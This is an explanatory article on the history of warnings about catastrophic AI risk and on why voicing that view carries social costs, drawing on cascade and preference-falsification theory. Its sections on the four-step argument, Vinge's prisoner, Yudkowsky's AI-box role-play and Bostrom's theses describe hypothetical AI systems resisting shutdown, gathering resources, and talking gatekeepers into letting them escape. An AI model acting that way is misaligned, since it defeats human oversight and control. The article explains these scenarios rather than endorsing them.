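# Making catastrophic AI risk credible to the public, and what it has cost people to hold that view

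## What is claimed and why saying it can be costly

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes harm on the scale of civilisation, up to human extinction. Since the 1950s a small but growing number of scientists, philosophers and writers have argued that the risk is real, and some have tried to convince people with no technical training. The idea long belonged to science fiction and a few specialist circles, but in September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction from AI in a speech to the European Parliament, as Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) recount in a critical review.

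People who hold the view in public have faced reactions ranging from mockery to political attack. The common label for someone who thinks AI may well cause human extinction is "doomer". It is usually dismissive, though some of the people it describes have adopted it ironically.

### The argument in four steps

Popular writers differ in vocabulary and in how sure they sound, but most of them build the claim from the same parts:

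1. Machines may come to surpass humans. A machine that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task is a superintelligence.
2. The goals of such a machine may differ from ours. Making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend is the problem of alignment.
3. A capable system has reason to gain resources and to resist anyone who tries to switch it off, almost whatever its goal is.
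4. Humans might then lose control for good.

The last step makes the risk existential, a term that covers both extinction and a permanent, severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Every step is hedged with a "may" or a "might", and small disagreements about each one compound into a large disagreement about the whole chain. A reader who gives each step a 50% chance, assuming the ones before it hold, gets about 6% for the whole chain, while one who gives each step 80% gets about 41%.

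Newcomers can reject the argument at any step. Someone who has watched a chatbot make up a reference may not believe that machines will ever outthink people. Others accept that they will but object that a computer only does what its programmers tell it to. Advocates answer that this is the problem, because an instruction leaves out most of what the person giving it cares about, and a system that follows it literally can do great damage to the things left out.

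The step about resources and the off switch doesn't require a machine to have ambition or a fear of death. It seems to, so it is probably the hardest step for most lay readers. Suppose a company tells a system to maximise the profits of a shipping line. More money and computing power would help it do that, and being switched off would prevent it. A good enough planner would therefore work out that it should stay on, without feeling anything about it. Readers who follow this far often still object to the final step, asking why nobody pulls the plug when computers depend on power stations, chip factories and the people who run them.

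Scholars have raised similar doubts. Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on the risk and found bold claims, often unsupported, and a tendency to describe AI in human terms. Several papers tied the danger to consciousness or sentience, and one supposed that an AI would acquire motives once it became aware of its own mortality. The shipping example doesn't rely on such assumptions. The reviewers also found little discussion of infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies, all of which affect whether humans could lose control. The review covers journal articles indexed by September 2024 and leaves out the books and blogs that, according to the reviewers, dominate the debate, so its criticism applies more to the academic version of the argument than to the popular one.

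### True, believed, safe to say

Bareis and colleagues hold that nobody can prove or disprove scenarios of AI catastrophe, only judge how plausible they are. People can therefore rely heavily on what others seem to think, and can easily confuse whether the claim is true, whether people believe it, and whether they can safely say so.

What people say about a risk, what they believe about it, and how serious it is can each differ from the others. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, imagine a graduate student with an opinion about a toxic spill. She plays down a danger she thinks is real when speaking to sceptical advisers, and exaggerates it to reporters who want a story. Neither audience learns what she believes, and knowing it would not establish how toxic the spill is. They also describe an official who privately considers a waste spill harmless but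 makes worried speeches about it because calm would look like indifference.

People arguing about AI often conflate what experts say, what they believe, and what is true. Those who say "If this were serious, the experts would be shouting" infer from experts' silence that they don't believe the risk is serious, and then conclude that it isn't. Others say "Look how many experts are shouting now", inferring that the experts believe their warnings and that the warnings are therefore true.

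### What a speaker can lose

Social cost is what a person loses by being known to hold a view. Ridicule is the easiest kind to inflict, since it takes only a joke at a conference or a comparison with a film. Harm to a career is slower and harder to see, as when a job offer never comes or a supervisor steers a student towards a safer topic. Some people lose money by giving up a salary or company shares in order to speak. Others face legal or political attack, such as a lawsuit, a subpoena or a denunciation by an official.

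In guilt by association, by contrast, listeners dismiss a speaker because of who else holds the view. The group a speaker is associated with can be broad. Bareis and colleagues trace Elon Musk, Peter Thiel, Marc Andreessen, Sam Altman and the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord to a single "longtermist" movement, one that gives great moral weight to the far future. Elsewhere in the paper they call Andreessen a tech accelerationist, someone who wants the technology to advance faster. Asking who backs an idea and who gains from it is ordinary, reasonable scrutiny, but a researcher with no tie to any of these men may still be dismissed because of them.

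Kuran and Sunstein treat disapproval as a tax on an opinion and approval as a subsidy. People may change what they say before anyone disapproves. For example, an official may shade her judgment in case the public later turns against her, which they call buying "reputational insurance". Some people, though, enjoy general scorn when a dissident circle rewards them for it with admiration or leadership, and critics of AI warnings point to the attention, political influence and investment that such warnings can attract. Whether speaking up harms or benefits someone therefore depends on the particular speaker.

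### Why private worry stays private

The economist Timur Kuran supplied the standard term for hiding one's opinion under social pressure. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, defined preference falsification as conveying a preference that differs from the one a person privately holds, where the private one is the position that person would take in a secret ballot. He wrote the choice as a sum:

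V(y | x) = R(y) + N(y | x)

In this formula, x is the private preference and y is the public one. R is what a person gains or loses in reputation by being known for y, and N is the value of integrity, which falls as y moves away from x. A person picks the y that makes the total largest.

Kuran deliberately left the disputed outcome out of the sum, because one ordinary person's voice has so little influence that she treats the outcome as given. Applied to AI, this explains why a researcher who thinks the technology might kill everyone, including her own family, may still keep quiet at work. Speaking would barely change the odds, and she could well lose her next grant.

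In Kuran and Sunstein's terms, she would be falsifying knowledge. They use "preference falsification" only for misstating what one wants, such as feigning support for a policy, and call misstating one's judgment of a risk "knowledge falsification". Common usage merges the two. For example, Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* presents Kuran's later book on the subject as a study of the gap between what people say they believe and what they do believe.

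When enough people hide a view, they mislead one another. According to *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023), the social psychologist Floyd Allport described an "illusion of universality of opinions" in 1924, and the term pluralistic ignorance followed in a 1931 book he wrote with his student Daniel Katz. The term means that members of a group are confidently wrong, in the same direction, about what the group thinks. Katz surveyed college students and found that most white fraternity members did not personally object to admitting racial minorities, but consistently voted to exclude them because each thought most of the others objected. The same thing happens face to face when students who are lost in a lecture see no raised hands and conclude that everyone else understands, or when bystanders take each other's inaction for calm, even in a room filling with smoke.

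A group can also overestimate how many of its members hold a view. A 1972 study of Vassar College, which was then markedly liberal, found that students overestimated how liberal their peers were. Its author attributed this to a conspicuous minority of very liberal students and staff. In the same way, a few outspoken people could make the staff of an AI laboratory seem more frightened than they are.

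### What politicians can say, and how opinions spread

Joseph Overton, a senior vice president of the Mackinac Center, a think tank in Michigan, developed the idea of the Overton window in the mid-1990s. Lehman (2009), the centre's president at the time, recalled that colleagues named the theory after Overton following his death in 2003. The Mackinac Center explains that the window contains the policies society widely accepts as legitimate at a given moment, which are the only ones politicians can safely support. A bold politician occasionally shifts the window, but it more often moves because values and norms change slowly.

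This original version concerns policies, such as a law to halt the training of large AI models, so strictly the belief that "AI could kill us all" is neither inside nor outside the window. People often use the term incorrectly, according to the Mackinac Center's *Lehman Talks Overton*, but the looser sense, the range of positions one can state in public without serious political or professional loss, is now common and more useful for AI. Lichtenberg (2026) uses it that way in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, writing that for years the extinction claim was mostly outside what people could say in politics without risking their careers. In either sense, the window's position doesn't show which views are true. The Mackinac Center accepts that errors and lies can move it, and cites the false belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

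Beliefs also spread because people sensibly learn from each other. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, say that an informational cascade occurs when someone who has watched others act does best to copy them, regardless of her own information. In their example, a paper is submitted to one journal after another. A second referee who hears that another journal rejected it leans towards rejection, and a third who knows of two rejections leans further.

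In the basic model of an informational cascade, people in a queue decide one after another whether to adopt something. Each has a private hint about whether adopting is worthwhile and sees what the people in front chose, but not their hints. If the first two adopt, the third adopts even when her own hint points the other way. Her choice then adds no new information, so everyone behind her is in the same position. If each hint is right 70% of the time, a long queue has about a one in four chance of settling on the wrong answer, although pooling the hints would almost certainly have revealed the right one. A profession could come to dismiss or accept a danger in this way, on the strength of a few early opinions, without anyone being afraid to disagree. Because the consensus rests on so little information, a small piece of public news can overturn it.

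An availability cascade is a self-reinforcing process in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people voice it, because people judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. Kuran and Sunstein combined this process with social pressure. Their main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State near a chemical waste dump. Two residents say the place is dangerous. A third has doubts but agrees aloud to avoid seeming stupid or callous. A fourth sees that everyone is alarmed and becomes sincerely alarmed herself, though she would have felt safe if she had heard the third resident's doubts.

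Most of Kuran and Sunstein's cases are scares they considered overblown, and they call the activists who try to set off such cascades "availability entrepreneurs". Someone who thinks AI risk is hype can apply their analysis unchanged. But Kuran and Sunstein grant that such campaigns sometimes bring a neglected problem to light, and in a footnote they describe social pressure working the other way. In their example, a newspaper columnist who can damage careers makes light of a danger, people who are worried pretend not to be, and most of society may end up dismissing a grave risk.

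### Ten worried researchers

An observer can infer very little from the number of people speaking, according to the model in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978). A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person will, the point at which the benefits of joining in begin to exceed the drawbacks. Thresholds vary with circumstances. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for striking than teachers with it, and a doctoral student presumably has a higher threshold for giving a public warning than a famous professor does.

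His own example is a crowd of 100 people on the verge of a riot, but the same process works in a smaller group. Ten researchers are all privately worried about AI, and their thresholds for speaking are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The one with threshold 0 speaks first, which is enough for the one with threshold 1 to speak, then the one with threshold 2, and so on until all ten have spoken.

If the researcher with threshold 1 had threshold 2 instead, the first researcher would still speak, but nobody else would, because everyone else would need to hear at least two people first. The average threshold would rise from 4.5 to 4.6, and the number of speakers would fall from ten to one. Granovetter's general rule is r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], where r(t) is the share of people who have acted by time t and F[r(t)] is the share whose thresholds are at or below r(t). The process stops when r(t + 1) = r(t).

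All twenty people are worried, and the two groups differ in only one of their ten thresholds. But a newspaper would describe the first group as an alarmed profession and the second as one eccentric with nine calm colleagues.

Silence therefore shows neither disbelief nor hidden belief. The nine who say nothing in the second group are as worried as the ten who speak up in the first, but we know this only because the example assumes it. An observer outside the room, who cannot see thresholds, could not tell them from nine quiet sceptics. Granovetter warns that it is hazardous to infer individual dispositions from collective outcomes, and his warning applies to both inferences. Secret ballots and anonymous surveys can help to distinguish disbelief from hidden belief.

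When many people suddenly speak up, that doesn't show there is new evidence either. If one outsider joins the lone speaker in the second group, two people are speaking, which is enough to bring in both researchers with threshold 2, and the other seven follow. Nine more people have now spoken, and none of them has learned anything new about AI. Kuran explained in a similar way why revolutions come as a surprise. So many of the Shah's opponents were still hiding their views in September 1977 that a CIA study judged his position very secure, sixteen months before the Iranian monarchy fell. New evidence can also make people more willing to speak, so the number of speakers alone doesn't show whether there is any. Lichtenberg applies the same caution to an Anthropic researcher's resignation in September 2026, whose enormous audience did not in itself make the warning more credible than earlier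 ones.

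## Early warnings, 1951 to 2013

Writers imagined machines taking over long before anyone had built an electronic computer. Samuel Butler warned of it in a newspaper in 1863, and Karel Čapek staged a robot revolt in his play *R.U.R.* in the early 1920s. Once computers existed, some of the mathematicians who worked with them gave the warning too, but few people heard it at first. Alan Turing, who had worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer in the 1930s, gave a twenty-minute talk on 15 May 1951 on the BBC's Third Programme, an evening radio service for serious music, literature and speech. Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, cites an estimate of around 90,000 listeners for a Third Programme broadcast two years earlier, when popular shows on the other BBC services drew a few million.

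Turing spent most of his 1951 talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, defending the idea that a computer could be a kind of brain. Near the end, while discussing why people dislike that idea, he warned that a machine that can think might think better than we do. Even if we kept it in its place "by turning off the power at strategic moments", he said, we would feel humbled as a species. He compared this with the possibility that the pig or the rat might supersede us, which hardly anyone disputes in theory, but which nobody worries about because we have lived with pigs and rats for so long. He thought the danger from machines was nearer, by which he meant some time in the next thousand years. Speakers on this subject usually reassured the audience that there was some human trait no machine could imitate, but Turing declined to do so.

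Other speakers in the same series did. Ten days earlier the physicist Douglas Hartree had told listeners that a computer carries out its instructions "literally and blindly". Jones could find only one review of any of the talks, by Martin Armstrong in the BBC's weekly *The Listener*. Armstrong said he disliked the idea of a thinking machine because it misused the word "think", not because it frightened him. Since he rejected the argument at its first step, he had no reason to consider the danger.

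Turing made his blunter remark, that we should at some stage expect the machines to take control, in another talk at about the same time. According to an introduction to *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, he gave the talk on *The '51 Society*, a BBC Home Service programme from Manchester in which a panel that regularly included local professors discussed a guest's presentation. He said that once machine thinking had started, it would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". He expected great opposition to building such machines unless religious tolerance had advanced a good deal since Galileo, and he thought intellectuals would object because they feared for their jobs.

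### Good's explosion

I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes with Turing during the war, supplied the mechanism. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that a good enough machine could be put to work designing a better one, at which point an "explosion" would follow and end either in Utopia or in "the extermination of the human race". He gave the famous version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), a paper that most writers date to 1965. It takes only a few lines:

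- An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
- Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better machines.
- An "intelligence explosion" would then leave human intelligence far behind.
- The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

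Good's argument is a short deduction from a definition that readers can follow without knowing anything about computers. But he published it in a technical paper of about fifty pages, most of them on meaning, memory and information retrieval. He also presented it as a hope, opening the paper with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, observes that people who quote Good nearly always leave out both that opening and the condition that the machine be docile. Even the Slate Star Codex post *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, which aims to show that leading researchers take the danger seriously, cuts the quotation off just before the condition.

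Good wrote that his remarks might seem fanciful to some readers but deserved emphasis "outside of science fiction". He also answered the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden, who had joked that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man when it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that for perhaps twice the cost of such a machine, people could build one far more intelligent than any man.

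He later lost that hope. In 1998, aged 82, he wrote in a biographical note for an IEEE Computer Society award that "survival" in his opening sentence should probably read "extinction". He thought that international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines taking over, and that people were lemmings. Nobody read the note aloud at the ceremony. Barrat learned of it years later from Good's former assistant, who was probably the only other person who knew it existed.

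### A date and a confession

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, called the event the technological singularity. According to his own list of nonfiction, he first wrote about it in print in a January 1983 opinion piece for the magazine *Omni*. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years, with the human era ending shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. He presented the paper at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center, and the *Whole Earth Review* ran a slightly altered version for general readers.

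Vinge admitted that he had only analogies, mostly to animals, for what would happen next. He wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be our tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. To explain why nobody could keep it locked up, he asked the reader to imagine being confined at home, with little access to the outside world, by masters who think a million times more slowly. One minute for the masters would be nearly two years for the prisoner. Sooner or later the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set the prisoner free.

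Vinge thought extinction possible and prevention hopeless, because any country that banned the technology would only ensure that someone else got it first. Worried readers could do little except try to influence how the singularity began. He acknowledged that he might be wrong. If single neurons compute far more than most people assumed, he wrote, the computers of 1993 could be ten orders of magnitude short of a brain, and the singularity might never come. He also repeated the writer Charles Platt's jibe that enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. Good, for example, had thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not within the twentieth century. A date makes a warning more vivid, but people also remember it if the date passes and nothing has happened.

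Some of Vinge's keenest readers were on the Extropians email list, a forum for people who wanted technology to overcome human limits. In September 1998 they spent two weeks debating whether ordinary humans could understand what came after them. The participants included Vinge and a young Eliezer Yudkowsky (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). These people already found the premise interesting, but most of the public had never heard of it.

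Bill Joy reached a far larger audience in April 2000. He was co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems and had co-chaired the US President's advisory committee on information technology. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) told readers of *Wired* that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. He wrote it as a confession, dating his unease to autumn 1998, when he ran into the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar after both had spoken at a technology conference. Readers who couldn't judge the technology could still see that a man who had made his name in computing was now afraid of it.

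Joy's essay got "a lot of buzz", according to a reply that July by Karin (2000), the director of a US supercomputing partnership. Joy took his concerns to forums of the Aspen Institute and to CNN. Kilty (2000) read the essay because the magazine *Brill's Content* had put Joy on its list of influential people, and was "badly disappointed". In *Bill Joy's Fears*, Kilty answered the essay premise by premise, beginning with the fear that humans might drift into dependence on machines, and noted that Joy had drawn on the manifesto of Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber. Joy had called Kaczynski's killings criminally insane and argued that the reasoning still needed an answer, but quoting him made it easy to discredit Joy by association. Whatever harm the essay did him, Joy had enough standing to be heard. However, AI was only one of the three dangers he described, and the essay did not lead to an organisation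 that could keep the subject in the news.

### Wishes, paperclips and a locked box

In 2000 Yudkowsky helped set up the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and he was still making its case in a 2025 book. He had no degree and no academic post. He wrote mainly online, for readers willing to follow an argument through hundreds of blog posts. Many of his devices are meant to counter the assumption that any intelligent thing will be roughly like a person.

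In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a device that can bring about any outcome but has no information about what its user cares about. If your elderly mother were trapped in a burning building and you asked the device to get her away from it, the device might blow up the gas main, which would throw her out of the building but kill her. You could add the condition that she must be alive, but you would then need another, and no short list of conditions covers everything you care about.

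Yudkowsky's alien examples address the same habit. In a chapter for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, he described old pulp magazine covers on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artists had assumed that a creature with a wholly different evolutionary history would find human women attractive. Yudkowsky argued that people make the same mistake when they expect an AI to be kind or resentful. His story *That Alien Message* (2008) puts humans in the machine's position, much as Vinge did. A humanity of geniuses discovers that it lives in a simulation run by much slower and duller beings, conceals how much it has worked out, and escapes.

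The best known of these devices is the paperclip maximiser, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which therefore converts the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. Writers usually credit it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who described it in a 2003 paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Yudkowsky had also written about an AI devoted to endless paperclips on the Extropians list in March 2003, so it is unclear which of them thought of it first. The goal is deliberately silly. Nobody has strong feelings about paperclips, which helps to separate how capable a machine is from whether its goals are any good. Many people took away a narrower lesson, that a careless factory owner might give a machine a bad order, but Yudkowsky has since said he meant a machine that ends up with a worthless goal nobody gave it.

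Yudkowsky used the AI-box role-play to answer people who said that a dangerous machine could be kept locked in a computer with no connection to the outside. He played the AI and a volunteer played its gatekeeper. They exchanged typed messages for at least two hours, and the gatekeeper could win just by continuing to refuse to let the AI out. In 2002 he ran it with two people who had said that nothing could persuade them, and both let him out. He later played three more games for money, winning one and losing two. His point was that the box is only as secure as its gatekeeper, and that if a human could talk his way out, a superintelligence presumably could too.

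This is thin evidence. There were five games, the volunteers came from circles already interested in the subject, and a gatekeeper in a game does not believe that humanity will die if he loses. Yudkowsky also insisted on keeping the conversations secret so that sceptics could not read the transcript and decide that the argument would not have worked on them. The secrecy meant outsiders had to take the result on trust.

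### Science fiction or religion

Wishes that go wrong and talking prisoners are old plots, so it isn't surprising that readers took the writing for science fiction. Vinge wrote novels and thought that science fiction writers had been the first to feel the singularity's effects. Yudkowsky wrote stories too, including a long Harry Potter fan fiction that he began in 2010. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, a critical survey by an artist and scholar, Grba (2025) accepts that science fiction can supply metaphors for thought experiments but denies that it can supply valid forecasts, because it is drama made for popular consumption. He adds that a much-loved story can make an idea seem established whether or not it is sound.

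Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued in his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI* that popular writing on robotics and AI repeats the pattern of Jewish and early Christian apocalypse, in which a corrupt world ends, a perfect one replaces it, and the righteous rise in new, glorified bodies. Kurzweil's hope of uploading minds into computers fits this pattern closely. People who find the singularity absurd call it "the rapture of the geeks", a phrase Grba repeats.

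In 2010, a member of LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky had founded, suggested that a future benevolent superintelligence might punish anyone who had known it was possible and had not helped to build it. The idea became known as Roko's basilisk, after the member's username and the mythical creature that kills with a look. Yudkowsky banned the topic, writing that the post had psychologically harmed some readers even if, as he hoped, its reasoning was wrong. Members said they had heard the same threat at Sunday school. Some critics suspected an attempt to frighten people into donating, and compared the donations to the medieval church's indulgences.

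The pattern fits the optimists better than the people giving warnings. Grba describes the singularity as a benevolent merging of humans and machines, which is close to Kurzweil's view and very unlike Good's lemmings or Vinge's remark about extinction. The Singularity Institute falls somewhere between the two groups, since it promised something like paradise if the first superintelligence were built correctly.

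Defenders reply that a resemblance in form doesn't settle whether a claim is true. A full description of nuclear war would also include a sudden end, a few survivors and prophets whom nobody heeded, yet the missiles exist. Yudkowsky had made the general point in his 2007 post *Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence*, arguing that true ideas also attract foolish believers, so their existence is weak evidence about whether an idea is true. That is right, but the resemblance may still help to explain why some people find the story compelling, which is a reason to give less weight to how sure they sound. It can't show what a machine would do, so critics also need objections to the argument itself. Grba objects that researchers have no agreed account of intelligence, and that the step from a generally intelligent system to a superintelligent one depends on an assumption about unlimited self-improvement.

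### Crackpots and proper scientific circles

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote Slate Star Codex, became interested in AI risk around 2007. He recalled that most people's response at the time was "Haha, come back when anyone believes this besides random Internet crackpots." They were judging the view by who held it, without objecting to the argument. As long as respectable people all did this, none of them had a reason to be the first to endorse it.

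Some academics did go on record, and their wording suggests they knew colleagues might disapprove. Andrew Davison, a professor of robot vision at Imperial College London, wrote on his website that he had taken the singularity very seriously since 2006, and admitted that he risked "going out on a limb in the proper scientific circles" by saying so. David McAllester, a machine learning researcher in Chicago, wrote on his blog that most computer science academics dismissed any talk of real success in AI. He thought it prudent to consider safety anyway, since nobody could say when that success would come.

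Others expressed the view without any obvious harm to their careers. Shane Legg ended his doctoral dissertation, *Machine Superintelligence*, by saying that a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power and that careful preparation might avert disaster. He later co-founded DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014 for about $500 million. Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University expected robots to surpass us by 2050 and welcomed them as our evolutionary heirs, and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* still asked him to write its article on robotics. Alexander collected these cases to show that serious researchers shared the concern, so they are not a fair sample of the field. They suggest that, at least for people with a technical record, embarrassment was more common in these years than losing a job. Yudkowsky was easier to dismiss because he had no such record.

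### A filmmaker's book

James Barrat made documentaries for National Geographic, Discovery and PBS before he wrote *Our Final Invention* (2013), which came out a year before Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He came from outside both the laboratories and the Singularity Institute, and he tells the story as a reporter's journey. In the chapter on Good, he drives through the Appalachians with hellfire preachers on the radio, dines at the steakhouse where Good ate on Saturdays, and reads the 1998 note in a car park outside a data centre. Readers are introduced to the intelligence explosion through Good, an eccentric codebreaker with a James Bond number plate, and learn when Barrat does that Good no longer expected it to end well.

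Seth Baum, who studied catastrophic risks, reviewed Barrat's book in *Our Final Invention: Is AI the Defining Issue for Humanity?* (2013), published on a blog hosted by *Scientific American*. He called the book a clear and compelling introduction and welcomed it as a counterweight to Kurzweil, whose tone he considered dangerously optimistic. He disclosed that he knew Barrat, that the book cited his research, and that he was an unpaid adviser to the former Singularity Institute. Few people worked on the subject, so a qualified reviewer without such ties would have been hard to find.

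Baum wrote that the topic was essentially never in the news, that most AI researchers dismissed the idea of a takeover, and that a newcomer could easily suppose that only "a few gullible eccentrics" took it seriously. He was less sure than Barrat that trouble was coming. He based his own case on the stakes. He thought a major AI event was much more probable than a major asteroid impact, and asteroids already had NASA's attention.

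Baum's main complaint was that Barrat gave only about half a chapter to what anyone could do about the risk. Baum thought people could either work out how to design safe AI or stop others from building dangerous AI, and he suggested that banning high-frequency trading might be a reasonable place to start.

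## Famous names and long explainers, 2014 to 2015

Baum's remark that the topic was essentially never in the news soon went out of date. In 2014 and early 2015, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates all said publicly that AI worried them, and newspapers covered it because of who they were. Over the same months, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the blogger Tim Urban tried to explain the argument itself to readers, Bostrom in a dense academic book and Urban in a very long essay full of jokes and stick figures.

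### Hawking, Musk and Gates

In spring 2014 the British newspaper *The Independent* published *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*. Hawking wrote the article with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had co-written the standard AI textbook, and two MIT physicists, Max Tegmark and the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek. To get the reader's attention, they began with a Johnny Depp film about a machine intelligence that was then in cinemas, even though comparisons with films had made earlier warnings easy to laugh at. They wrote that dismissing intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake in history".

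They then argued briefly that no physical law stops anyone from arranging particles to compute better than a brain does, and that a machine that reached superhuman intelligence could go on improving its own design, as Good had said. They wrote that AI's short-term effects depend on who controls it, and its long-term effects on "whether it can be controlled at all". They also asked what we would do if an alien civilisation sent a message saying that it would arrive in a few decades. They thought we would hardly tell it to call when it got here, yet people were treating AI in more or less that way. The comparison helps answer the objection that superintelligence is a long way off, because decades of warning would be a reason to start preparing.

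In *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence*, Muehlhauser (2015) attributed the alien message to Russell but expected people to credit Hawking because he was the most famous of the four authors. *The Independent* named only Hawking in its headline. So did the technology site TechRadar, in *Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control*, which also turned the argument into one about a phone assistant taking over. The headlines left out Russell, the only AI researcher among the four, which made it easy to reply that the warning came from people outside the field.

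The article named four institutes doing serious research on the problem. Hawking, Tegmark and Russell sat on the advisory board of one of them, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, as the University of Cambridge (2014) mentioned when it publicised the article. The author notes under the article listed posts and prizes but not these board seats. The seats are no reason to doubt the argument, but readers relying on the authors' standing might have wanted to know about them.

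Musk, who ran the car company Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, said in October 2014 that with AI "we are summoning the demon". The image is easy to remember, but it also reminds people of evil machines in films and sounds religious. A *Slate* article that Slate Star Codex quoted at length agreed with Musk that scientists and policymakers should work together on the problem, but complained that talk of demons might get in the way. Gates was calmer and said only that he didn't understand why some people were not concerned.

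*Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) reports that Musk also gave $10 million for research on keeping AI safe, of which $1.5 million was to go to a centre led by Bostrom. A donation can be a costly signal, which makes a statement more believable because an insincere person would be unlikely to spend the money, but $10 million was a small sum for someone as rich as Musk.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit co-founded by Tegmark, published an open letter on AI. It asked for more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial, and mentioned avoiding "potential pitfalls" but not extinction. Thousands of people signed, including the three founders of DeepMind. A researcher who would have been embarrassed to talk about demons could sign such a letter with almost no social risk. For the same reason, a signature showed that someone supported research,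 but not that they feared a catastrophe.

### Bostrom's book

Oxford University Press published Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014, and Gates and Musk recommended it enthusiastically. Brundage reviewed it for the journal *Futures* and called it by far the best work on the subject to date, clearer and more rigorous than earlier conference papers and journalistic books. Bostrom wanted to overturn what he called the "null hypothesis", the view that nobody needs to take the future risks of AI seriously today.

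He considered several routes to superintelligence, including genetic enhancement of people, and judged AI the most plausible because software is easy to copy, edit and run on more hardware. To show how far it might go, he borrowed a comparison from Yudkowsky, that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence. He expressed the speed of the change as a ratio:

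growth in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. While human engineers do most of the work, the effort grows only as fast as the project can add people and money. After what Bostrom called the crossover point, the system does most of the work, so every improvement adds to the effort behind the next one. Growth then accelerates unless further improvement becomes harder at least as fast as the effort grows. If growth does accelerate, one project might get far enough ahead of the others to achieve its goals worldwide.

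Bostrom makes two further claims to explain why this could be bad for us. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. An agent as clever as Einstein could want only to count the blades of grass in a yard. His instrumental convergence thesis is his version of the argument that a machine with almost any goal has reason to gather resources and stay switched on. He added that it would also try to keep its goal unchanged. If both claims are right, a superintelligence is dangerous by default, and its designers have to choose its goals with great care.

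Bostrom hedged most of this, and wrote in the preface that he had probably made many mistakes. But he also gave readers images they could repeat to others. In one, some sparrows decide to raise a baby owl to help and protect them, ignoring the few who ask whether this is a good idea. In another, humans are small children playing with a bomb.

Several experts disputed his account of a rapid takeover. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence just means being good at many mental tasks, each with its own methods, so there is no single place to improve it and no plausible way for one project to outpace the rest of the world. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it improve faster, which weakens the idea that extra effort would bring an intelligence explosion. Yoshua Bengio, a leading neural network researcher, suggested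 that growing complexity might stop AI from improving beyond some point, and that the same might be true of human intelligence. He pointed out that whales and elephants have bigger brains than humans but are not superintelligent.

Brundage accepted that Bostrom had not settled the matter, and thought the book offered few specific proposals for society. For example, Bostrom wanted to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, but said little about which ones or how to do this. Baum had made a similar complaint about Barrat's book. Brundage still concluded that Bostrom had refuted the null hypothesis, since a fast intelligence explosion only has to be possible to be worth studying.

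### Urban's essay

Urban published the first part of *The AI Revolution* on his blog, Wait But Why, on 22 January 2015. According to a Product Hunt reader who made a shortened version, the essay was 23,532 words long and took about an hour and a half to read. Y Combinator (2018), a start-up investor, wrote that people had read his posts on AI, Musk and the search for aliens millions of times, but gave no figure for AI alone. The Future of Life Institute recommended the essay as a "perfect primer for the layperson" (Guan, 2015). Researchers later tested its effect on readers in an experiment.

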